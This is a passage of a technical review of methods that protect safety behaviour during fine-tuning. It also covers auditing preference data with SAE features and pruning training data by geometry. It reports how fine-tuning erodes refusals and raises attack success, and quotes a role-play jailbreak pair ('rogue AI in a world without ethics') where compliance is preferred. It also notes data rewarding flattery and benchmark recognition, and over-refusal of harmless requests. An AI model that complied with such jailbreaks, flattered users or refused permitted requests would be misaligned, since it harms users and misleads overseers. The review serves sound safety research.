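The loss penalises P(AB), the part of the weight update that the paper treats as critical for alignment, in proportion to its Fisher sensitivity. In the paper's example with two weights, the Fisher matrix F is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the penalty is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.01. Other terms in the loss stabilise the rest of the update and discourage the two parts from overlapping.

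Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix using the loss on the new task. This is a weakness because the matrix's top eigenvectors are the directions that matter most for that task, and these may not be the ones that matter for safety. They tested the link to safety with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts, and found that even small updates along these directions reduced refusals. But such updates may strongly affect many other behaviours too.

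In tests on one Llama 3 model, AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, stayed within a few points of full fine-tuning. The tests didn't include another defence or the same penalty on random directions, so we can't tell how much the Fisher matrix contributes beyond keeping the update small.

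### Guard models

Some developers use a guard model to screen requests before they reach the main model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions. Their defence runs a set of safety prompts through both the original model and the one in training, then penalises differences between their activations along 32 directions per layer, chosen largely to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The penalty increases when its gradient opposes the task gradient. It also weights some directions more than others. The researchers call these weights Fisher information, although the formula uses the size of the activations and no gradients.

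| Guard model | Refusals before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

These percentages come from a keyword search on answers to 20 harmful prompts, so a single answer changes them by five points. LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of the prompts even before fine-tuning, which suggests that refusal is a poor measure for a classifier. The collapse of Granite Guardian is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may simply have broken the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, none of its answers counted as refusal or compliance, and the measured distance between harmful and benign activations was exactly zero.

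The better evidence is a larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%, and fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6%. But Hossain and colleagues don't report accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so the penalty may work partly by stopping the model from learning. They also don't report results for any other defence.

Their measurements also raise doubts about penalising drift. In Granite Guardian, the penalty reduced movement within the safety subspace by only 37%, but it restored the distance between harmful and benign prompts to 93% of its original value. In WildGuard, it left movement almost unchanged (17.17 compared with 17.21), while refusals rose from 5% to 20%. Keeping harmful and benign prompts apart may matter more than limiting how far each activation moves.

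### The alignment-collapse theorem

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if it starts out perpendicular to every safety-related direction. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** safety depends strongly on a few directions in weight space and hardly at all on the others.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient is at first almost perpendicular to those few directions.
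- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions.

A model with two weights can show how these combine. Let x be a weight that matters for the task and s a weight that matters for safety, with both starting at 0. Suppose the safety loss is ½λs² and the task loss is −x + cxs. The gradient of the task loss is

(−1 + cs, cx)

At the start this is (−1, 0), so training moves only x and safety seems to be in no danger.

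The safety loss is quadratic in the displacement s, so doubling s makes the loss four times as large. This follows from the assumption that the model starts with the best possible safety behaviour, where the slope of the loss is zero and the leading term is therefore the squared one.

The displacement of s grows with the square of time. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so early on x grows at a rate of about 1 and x ≈ t. The gradient for s is then cx ≈ ct, which starts at zero and increases steadily. After time t, s has moved by about −½ct².

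Putting this displacement into the safety loss gives

½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8

If λ = 8 and c = 1, the loss is t⁴. At t = 0.1, s has moved by 0.005 and the loss is 0.0001. At t = 0.2, s has moved by 0.02 and the loss is 0.0016. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the loss by sixteen, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

For a full model, Springer and colleagues expand the path of the weights θ in the same way:

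θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Here g is the initial fine-tuning gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but Hg can have a large one. If γ is the size of that component, weighted by how sensitive safety is to it, the safety loss grows as γ²t⁴/8.

### What the theorem leaves open

The main version of the theorem assumes that the starting model's answers match the ideal ones exactly, which no real model achieves. An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition near the starting weights. The theorem also assumes continuous gradient descent, whereas real training takes discrete steps on small batches. It applies only early in training, while the expansion is still accurate. If the initial gradient overlaps slightly with the sensitive directions, that overlap matters more than the curvature for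 a brief period at the very start.

The proof has a more serious gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss omits terms of cubic order in the total displacement. The total displacement grows in proportion to t, because the other weights move freely, so the omitted terms can be of order t³. The predicted loss is of order t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001, so the omitted terms could outweigh the predicted loss.

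Suppose the safety loss in the toy model is 4(s + ½x²)² instead of 4s². Its sensitivity at the starting point is the same, and all three conditions still hold. But the path x ≈ t, s ≈ −½t² now runs along the bottom of a curved valley, where the safety loss stays close to zero. The appendix covers the case where the sensitive directions turn during training, but the t⁴ result there requires the coupling to be stronger than the effect of the turning. The three conditions therefore describe one way that safety could collapse, but they don't establish Springer and colleagues' claim that the collapse is "structurally inevitable".

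Their experiments test only part of the theory. In Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, a few eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix F were much larger than the rest, as low-rank sensitivity requires. The researchers fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes Δ. When they trained all the weights, bad medical and financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and most harmless datasets scored much lower. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

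Computing the overlap score requires the weight changes, so it can replace a safety test after fine-tuning but can't predict the damage beforehand. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which currently takes too much computation, or check whether the safety loss grows as t⁴. Training on harmless data didn't always damage safety. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63 out of 5, but Llama's score only moved from 1.11 to 1.10 after the same training.

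### Whether the defences last

The theorem describes training with no defence, so it doesn't directly show that projection fails. In the original toy model, if we remove the s entry from the gradient at every step, s stays at 0 however strong the coupling is. Projecting only once, or choosing data whose initial gradient looks safe, would not keep it there. Springer and colleagues accept that a projection could work if it kept tracking the sensitive directions, so their objection is strongest against defences that rely on a map of those directions made before training.

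All three defences above rely on such a map to some extent. Asif and Amiri keep the refusal directions fixed so that the target can't move during training. In their longest reported run, the drift still rose at every checkpoint with RefusalGuard, reaching 0.11 at checkpoint 1,000, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 12%. Without the penalty, the drift reached 0.31 and attacks succeeded 41% of the time. RefusalGuard slowed the damage considerably, but there is no sign in these figures that the damage had stopped.

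Hossain and colleagues update the weights on their 32 directions every 50 steps but never recompute the directions, and their training lasted only about 190 steps. Das and colleagues identify their directions once and reuse them. None of the three teams reports fine-tuning a protected model again without the protection. The defences therefore answer the objection for short training, but it is still unknown whether they would for longer training. BLOCK-EM's penalty on concept features also worked at first, before misalignment returned through other directions.

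Guo and colleagues saw a similar limit with LoRA and ASAM (an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss), neither of which targets safety directions. Both methods reduced the early drop in refusals, but their protection weakened as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Even a perfectly up-to-date projection would be of limited use if safety and ordinary ability depended on the same directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that they do. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version and took the main directions of the difference, which many defences treat as the safety subspace.

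The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. The share of the weight update that fell within the supposed safety subspace was about the same in both cases, and no larger than for a random subspace of the same size. But keeping only that part of the update preserved more of the mathematical skill or harmfulness than a random projection did. Any update in these directions seems to have an unusually large effect, whether or not it is harmful.

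In another test, they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and then removed the update's component in the safety subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics performance, whereas removing a subspace specific to safety should have left mathematics mostly intact. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and hurt mathematics less.

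This is strong evidence against a common way of finding a safety subspace, and it adds to the doubts about AlignGuard-LoRA, whose directions come from the task loss. It is weaker evidence against RefusalGuard, which uses directions tied to refusal in activation space and applies its penalty during training. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts overlap in activation space, but Asif and Amiri found small losses in task performance after harmless training, which suggests that the separation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

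Two low-rank subspaces can overlap, so the finding that safety is low-rank doesn't settle the dispute. Guo and colleagues found that refusals depended on roughly 8 directions and science questions on roughly 11, so both were low-rank. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the low-rank account as contested and presents a software library built partly so that developers can test that account on their own models.

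The library also addresses the difficulty of comparing these defences. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing the damage, and most teams test their method on their own fine-tuned model and judge answers in their own way. Some methods are much simpler than protecting a subspace throughout training. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. RefusalGuard, AlignGuard-LoRA and the guard-model penalty would each need to outperform such repairs at the same task accuracy, but the studies that introduced them don't report that comparison.

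## Predicting what preference data will teach, and changing it

The defences in the previous section protect a behaviour the developer already knows about, but with preference data, developers often don't know what to protect. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and the chosen responses may differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody meant to reward.

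*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) uses SAE features to look for such differences before training, then compares several ways to stop a model from learning them. Goodfire, the interpretability company that produced the work, is building the methods into a commercial product. The main test case is Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 made for its Olmo 3 models.

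The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary example answers. They then trained the resulting model on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without training a separate reward model.

### From response pairs to predictions

The researchers train an SAE on the starting model's activations and run it over both responses in every pair. For each response, they record the share of tokens on which each feature is active. The SAE has about 65,000 features, and a single recognisable behaviour is often split across several of them, so they group features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters.

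Each feature in a cluster scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score for the pair is the average of its features' scores. For example, if two of a cluster's four features pass the threshold only in the chosen response, one passes in both responses, and one passes in neither, the cluster's score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

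A positive score doesn't mean much by itself, because longer responses activate more features of every kind. The researchers therefore sort the pairs into 512 groups by content and compare the average score inside each group with the average outside it. If a cluster of refusal features averages −0.30 on pairs about weapons and −0.05 elsewhere, the difference of −0.25 suggests that those pairs discourage refusals in particular.

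They form the groups from the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. Otherwise the test would only recover the differences used to form the groups. They also discard any difference that changes sign between two halves of the data.

A second version of the analysis starts with the prompts that most strongly express some cluster of features, then tests whether their chosen and rejected responses differ in an unusual way. This can separate data that favour refusing dangerous requests from data that favour refusing ordinary requests for advice, which an average over the whole dataset would mix together.

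To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster changed in its answers. Predicted and observed changes agreed with an R² of 0.9 for the first version of the analysis and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. The team expected the second R² to be lower because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

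The impressive R² of 0.9 comes from a test that is easier than it sounds, because the prompts came from the training data and the same SAE features were used to measure both the prediction and the outcome. DPO is also designed to make a model's answers more like the chosen responses, so a cruder measure of how the chosen and rejected responses differ, such as word counts, might also predict much of the outcome. The paper doesn't report such a baseline.

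### What the audit found in Dolci

The most serious finding was a set of preference pairs that favour complying with unsafe requests, often ones with a fictional setting. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, includes a prompt that has the model play a rogue AI in a world without ethics, looking for a dealer in some substance. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses.

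DPO did weaken the model's safeguards. Across several benchmarks, the rate of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The rate rose from 7.4% to 19.7% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. *Where do LLM values come from*, a separate study, also found that Olmo 3 became safer during ordinary fine-tuning and less safe during DPO.

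The version that starts from prompts found stranger patterns. Some pairs favoured answers that flattered people who asked confused physics questions, and others favoured answers that added links on sensitive topics. Another cluster favoured answers that may have helped the model recognise well-known benchmarks. The oddest cluster contained fan fiction in which characters bathe in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. Ai2 notes that researchers already knew to test for harmful requests, but that this method found the fan fiction though no one had defined it as something to monitor.

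Ai2 also explains that the work depended on open data because the researchers needed the individual pairs, the model from before preference training, the training recipe and a common set of evaluations. With most commercial models, only the developer has all of these. Goodfire has put the Dolci clusters in a public viewer, so anyone can inspect the pairs behind a prediction.

A more common approach is to look for the examples responsible for a problem after it appears. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* ranked the preference pairs used for OLMo 2 by their link to a harmful behaviour, then removed the top 30,000 or swapped their chosen and rejected labels, and trained again. *Where do LLM values come from* objects that some example will rank highest for any behaviour, so a ranking can't explain why the examples that discourage the behaviour didn't prevail. A prediction has to account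 for both kinds of example.

### Training as multiplication by an exponential

Bhalla and colleagues use a standard result to relate the possible fixes to each other. Preference training looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the original probability of response y, π(y) its probability after training and r(y) its reward. The quantity to maximise is

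Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the weight of this divergence.

To find the best π, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into the first expression, π₀ cancels and leaves

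β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)]

Only the second term depends on π. It is another KL divergence, so the expression is largest when π = π\*. Optimal training therefore multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results.

If the reward is a sum of separate scores, such as accuracy plus formatting, the exponential of the reward is a product with one factor for each score. In principle, we can cancel the formatting factor without changing the accuracy factor.

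Suppose a question has a plain answer and a heavily formatted one, each with a probability of 0.5 before training, and β is 1. The plain answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for formatting. The formatted answer scores 0 for accuracy but 2 for formatting, because the people comparing the two like how it looks. Their weights are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 and 0.5 × e² = 3.69, so the formatted answer has a probability of 73% after training. Without the formatting score, the weights would be 1.36 and 0.5, and the plain answer would have a probability of 73% instead.

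### Four places to cancel a concept

The most direct fix is reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward. In the example, subtracting 2 from the formatted answer leaves rewards of 1 and 0, and the plain answer gets its 73%. DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from, so the method adds an offset inside the loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function and Δ is how far training has already shifted the model towards the chosen response. The scores s⁺ and s⁻ measure the concept in the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength. The score can be an SAE feature's activation, a probe's output or a projection onto a concept direction.

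Training pushes the model towards the chosen response with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)), where λ(s⁺ − s⁻) is the offset. At the start Δ is 0, so without an offset this factor is 0.5. If the chosen response is much more formatted and the offset is 2, the factor falls to 0.12, because formatting already accounts for the choice. If the rejected response is more formatted and the offset is −2, the factor rises to 0.88.

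Inoculation prompting makes the correction in the prompt, which asks for the unwanted trait during training, for example with the instruction "Use bold formatting heavily." Suppose this instruction raises the odds of the formatted answer from 1 to e² = 7.4. The odds that fit the preference data are only e = 2.7, so training has to reduce the odds by a factor of 2.7. When the instruction is removed, the same reduction applies to the original odds of 1 and lowers them to 0.37, a probability of 27%. This works only if what the model learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. A weaker instruction would cancel only part of the preference data's effect.

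Steering during training makes the correction in the activations, as preventative steering and CAFT do.

The last option is to filter the data. Example filtering drops whole pairs in which the concept seems to explain the choice, while token filtering drops only the words that express the concept.

This account assumes the concepts are independent. If accurate answers also tend to be well formatted, a formatting score will partly measure accuracy, and subtracting it will penalise accuracy too. The formula also describes the optimum, which one pass of DPO at a low learning rate may not reach. It explains why such different methods might have similar effects, but we can't use it to predict which will work best.

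### Planted traits and over-formatting

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the methods on traits they had planted in the training data, including formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the answers in the ordinary fine-tuning data to show the trait. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the chosen response showed it. In the goblin experiment, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

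Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially. Token filtering was less reliable for traits such as formality and cheerfulness, which are spread across a whole response, because removing a few words leaves the rest of the tone in place. Goblin mentions are easier to filter because they depend on particular words.

The concept directions here were differences of means from separate examples. They detected every trait with scores of at least 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their performance varied much more when they were used as steering vectors. On a combined 0-to-2 rating of the trait, relevance and fluency, the best result was 1.58 for overconfidence and 0.20 for avoiding conflict. AxBench also found that differences of means were good at detecting concepts but poor at steering.

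Reward shaping and filtering need a direction only for detection, which may be one reason they did better than steering in the later experiments. Detection was probably easier here than in natural data, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the examples used to find the directions.

Over-formatting is a more realistic test because the unmodified Dolci data cause it. The researchers counted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes in the model's answers. In each run, they tried to suppress one of the five and measured all of them. They defined full recovery as a return to the model's rate before DPO.

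Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to full recovery while mostly preserving accuracy on OLMES, Ai2's collection of benchmarks. But the results depended heavily on the detector. Suppressing one kind of formatting also usually reduced the others. A linear probe for bold text, for instance, seems to respond to formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but reduced formatting less. The team suggests that an SAE may have separate features for bold text in different contexts, so using one misses the others.

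A simple text search can find bold text or an emoji exactly. The researchers used one to measure the results, to filter examples, and to decide which pairs should get inoculation prompts. They didn't try it with token filtering or reward shaping, the two most successful methods, so we don't know whether the internal scores contributed anything to either.

### Strengthening safeguards

For unsafe compliance, the team wanted the model to refuse more harmful requests than it had before DPO. In each starting model, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then scored each response by its largest projection onto that direction.

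Example filtering dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. Reward shaping reduced the influence of such pairs on training and increased the influence of pairs in which the chosen response refused. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which should be low, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model complied with, which should be high.

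| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Steering | Example filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

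Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in all four models, and OLMES accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. However, it also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, and three of the four complied with fewer of these requests than they had before DPO. Some of the reduction in harmful responses therefore comes from the models refusing more requests in general.

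Goodfire describes the debugged training as improving both safety and performance. This is true of benchmark accuracy, but it leaves out this drawback. Example filtering looks like the better compromise for some purposes, because it kept compliance with harmless requests above 93% in every model and cut harmful responses to below 6% in three of them. All these figures are for the best setting of each method, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

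The first version of steering pushed the model away from refusal while it trained on chosen responses, so that it would have to learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. Unexpectedly, the refusal direction had less influence on the model's behaviour after this training. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that training bypassed the edit because the data rewarded compliance. Something similar happened in BLOCK-EM, where misalignment returned through features that the penalty didn't cover.

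Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, which gives the model less reason to learn that refusing is bad. With this method, 8.8% of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses were harmful instead of 17.9%, with no loss of compliance on harmless requests.

Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve results on safeguards, and often did not improve them at all, so the team left it out of the comparison. It had worked well on planted traits, where a short instruction could describe exactly what the researchers had added. The unsafe pairs in Dolci are more varied, which may make them harder to describe in a short instruction.

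### Narrow behaviours and personality

The methods did much worse on the four narrow behaviours that the audit found. Lower numbers are better in every row of this table.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best method using internal features | Text-matching filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a hidden benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% | – |
| Fan-fiction tropes, average rating | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
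| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 399 | 354 |
| Praise for physics questions, rating | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | – |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing the 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a web address reduced them most. For fan fiction, too, a keyword filter did slightly better than removing the cluster that the SAE had found. The audit correctly predicted that all four behaviours would increase, but that gave the researchers little control over them.

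One reason is that the preference pairs may not be the only cause. The researchers found a much larger cluster of the same fan fiction in the data used for ordinary fine-tuning in the Olmo pipeline. Other preference pairs that favour fan fiction in general could then strengthen a tendency the model already had. Bhalla and colleagues also think these behaviours combine several concepts, such as physics and flattery, and that the data may contain too few examples to separate them.

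Changing the model's personality was easier. The team used reward shaping to make Llama-3.1-8B more playful in all its answers, and the trait became stronger as they increased λ. Average accuracy over 17 tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points at λ = 1, by 1.4 at λ = 4 and by 10.7 at λ = 32. At the highest setting, the model solved almost none of the logic puzzles in one benchmark, compared with 25.5% before.

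The side effects nearly disappeared when they applied the method to a small part of the data. They made the model's style more poetic using only about 6,400 pairs whose chosen response contained creative writing. The model's rating on a creative-writing benchmark rose by 40 points on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, while its other answers hardly changed. Average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary DPO, even at λ = 64.

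This is one of the better examples of control in the sense used here, since the researchers chose the change in advance, tested it on new prompts and found little damage elsewhere. But they don't report whether it survives further training, or whether asking the model for a poetic style would have worked as well. Another language model selected the pairs by reading the responses and picking out the creative writing, so the selection that kept the side effects small didn't come from the model's geometry.

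### Is the geometry needed?

Goodfire argues that its method has an advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach, while the features measure it directly. The company reports no experiment comparing the two. The claim is also too strong, because the features measure differences between the responses as the starting model represents them, and what the model will learn from those differences still has to be inferred.

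Other methods produce readable descriptions of preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preferences into written principles and tests them with AI annotators. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses SAEs to describe seven preference datasets with a small number of features.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies SAEs to text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. An audit with SAE features therefore doesn't need access to the model that will be trained. One of the paper's SAEs gave more than four times as many readable features as principal component analysis did.

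*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions made from activations with those of a language model that reads the training data. It studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from training data that seem unrelated to that preference. The method averages the starting model's activations over the training data, then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers a question such as what its favourite animal is. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B gave the relevant answer.

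| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o and a keyword search both scored zero on all four preferences. But they had little chance, because people, language models and keyword filters had already screened the data to make it look unrelated to these preferences. The activation method predicted the first two changes well, greatly underestimated the third and got the direction of the fourth wrong. Wang and colleagues also used the best result from a range of strengths as the prediction, which is easier than choosing a strength in advance. The method also requires someone to suspect a particular preference, such as one for pandas, before checking for it.

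*Where do LLM values come from* compares activations with text embeddings more fairly. The researchers used each to predict which of 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property, would become stronger or weaker after training on various datasets. Activations predicted the changes better for DPO, and text embeddings did better for ordinary fine-tuning.

Activations had their clearest advantage over text embeddings on a dataset of buggy code, which made the model express some safety-related values less. The text embeddings captured only ordinary coding questions and failed to predict this change, while the activations predicted it moderately well. Still, the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect their approximations were too simple. They found that many of the values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, which may explain part of the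 methods' success. Text embeddings are also a weaker baseline than a capable language model asked to predict the effects of training.

The study also found a case that could mislead any method based on comparing the two responses. In one dataset, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so comparing them suggested that training would make Olmo safer, but it made Olmo less safe because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. Bhalla and colleagues' predictions also leave out the model's own answer, so they could fail in the same way on data that differ greatly from what the model normally writes.

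The case is stronger for using internal scores to change training than for using them to read the data, since reward shaping improved safeguards when inoculation prompting did not. But the loss formula works with any score for the unwanted concept, including one from a classifier that reads only the text. Bhalla and colleagues used such a classifier, WildGuard, to count refusals in their steering experiments, but they don't report putting its scores into the loss in place of the projections and comparing the results.

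## Pruning and reweighting training data by geometry

Bhalla and colleagues filtered preference data by the concepts in each response. A less specific approach selects examples by where they lie in representation space, regardless of what the concepts are. Researchers usually use it to get the same model from less data. Control would mean using the data to choose which of several possible solutions a model learns. The methods for that are newer and rely on a different kind of geometry.

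### Distance from a cluster centre

A pretrained network turns each training example into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into k clusters, whose centres are the averages of their members. Each example's score is its distance from the nearest centre. Researchers call examples near a centre "easy", because they are typical and probably resemble many others, and call examples far from every centre "hard".

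Suppose three photos of cats have the embeddings (3, 4), (−3, 0) and (0, −4), and three photos of dogs have (19, 0), (20, 0) and (21, 0). The cluster centres are (0, 0) and (20, 0). The cats are 5, 3 and 4 away from their centre, while the dogs are 1, 0 and 1 away from theirs. Keeping the hardest half of the data therefore leaves three cats and no dogs, and keeping the easiest half does the reverse.

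Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, proposed a score of this kind and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pruning with any of the scores they tried worsened the imbalance between classes, so they partly rebalanced the classes afterwards. Training on the hardest 80% of ImageNet then gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it.

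The best existing score, called memorisation, measures how much including an example in training raises the probability of its correct label. Unlike memorisation, the clustering score doesn't need labels or a great deal of computation. It did as well or better until the researchers cut the dataset to somewhere between 70% and 80% of its original size. Changing the number of clusters by a factor of ten in either direction made no difference. Most of the other scores, including several that had worked on smaller datasets, did poorly on ImageNet.

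### Hard examples or easy ones

Sorscher and colleagues also developed a theory of when pruning should help. In their setup, a "teacher" model with weights T labels random inputs x by the sign of T · x, and a "student" model of the same form is trained to recover T from the labelled examples. An example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's decision boundary, where the label changes.

For instance, if T = (1, 0), the inputs (3, 1) and (0.1, 2) are both positive. A student whose direction is rotated clockwise from the teacher's misclassifies the easy input, (3, 1), once the error exceeds about 72 degrees, but it misclassifies the hard one, (0.1, 2), once the error exceeds about 3 degrees. When data are plentiful, the student soon learns roughly the right direction, and only hard examples can refine it. When data are scarce, a student trained only on hard examples overfits, so easy ones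 are better. The better choice also switched from easy to hard examples as the amount of data grew for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Without pruning, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. In theory, pruning more aggressively as the dataset grows can make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. But this requires a very accurate score. If the boundary used for scoring is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable when about 30% of the data or less remains.

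The ImageNet method also differs from the theory because it measures distance from a cluster centre rather than from a decision boundary. In the example with cats and dogs, the cat at (−3, 0) is among the three hardest photos by the clustering score, but it is farther than any other photo from a boundary midway between the two clusters.

Later theory accounts for wrong labels. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, simulated training with plentiful or scarce data and accurate or flawed labels. Keeping only hard examples beat using all the data in just one of the four combinations, plentiful data with accurate labels.

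Dohmatob and colleagues use this theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the 59,000 they came from. But on the hardest questions, models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples scored 28.4% and models fine-tuned on a million scored 64.9%. They suggest that the base model was already strong on average questions and weak on the hardest ones. This fits the theory, but the figures come from separate studies with different training sets, and the explanation came after the results.

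Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derives a more extreme rule. For inputs with N dimensions and a much larger number of examples P, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 dimensions and 4,000 examples, that is 80 examples, or 2%. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P), which in this case is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants.

This improvement is less surprising than it looks, because the slower rate arises from the student minimising squared error, which is a poor choice for this task. Sorscher and colleagues' student gets the faster rate from random data without pruning. The result is also clearest when the pruning direction is perfect, and anyone who had that direction could use it as the classifier.

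### Semantic duplicates

Web data contain many copies of the same text, and text matching finds most of the exact ones. SemDeDup (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) also looks for documents that differ in wording but mean nearly the same thing. It embeds and clusters the documents, compares those within each cluster, and keeps only one document from each group whose similarity exceeds a threshold. For example, two documents with embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so SemDeDup would remove one of them at a threshold of 0.95 but keep both at 0.97.

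Comparing every pair among 100 million documents takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, but splitting them into 10,000 equal clusters and comparing only within each cluster reduces this to about 5 × 10¹¹. D4, also from 2023, then clusters the remaining documents again and removes those closest to the cluster centres, much as Sorscher and colleagues did with images.

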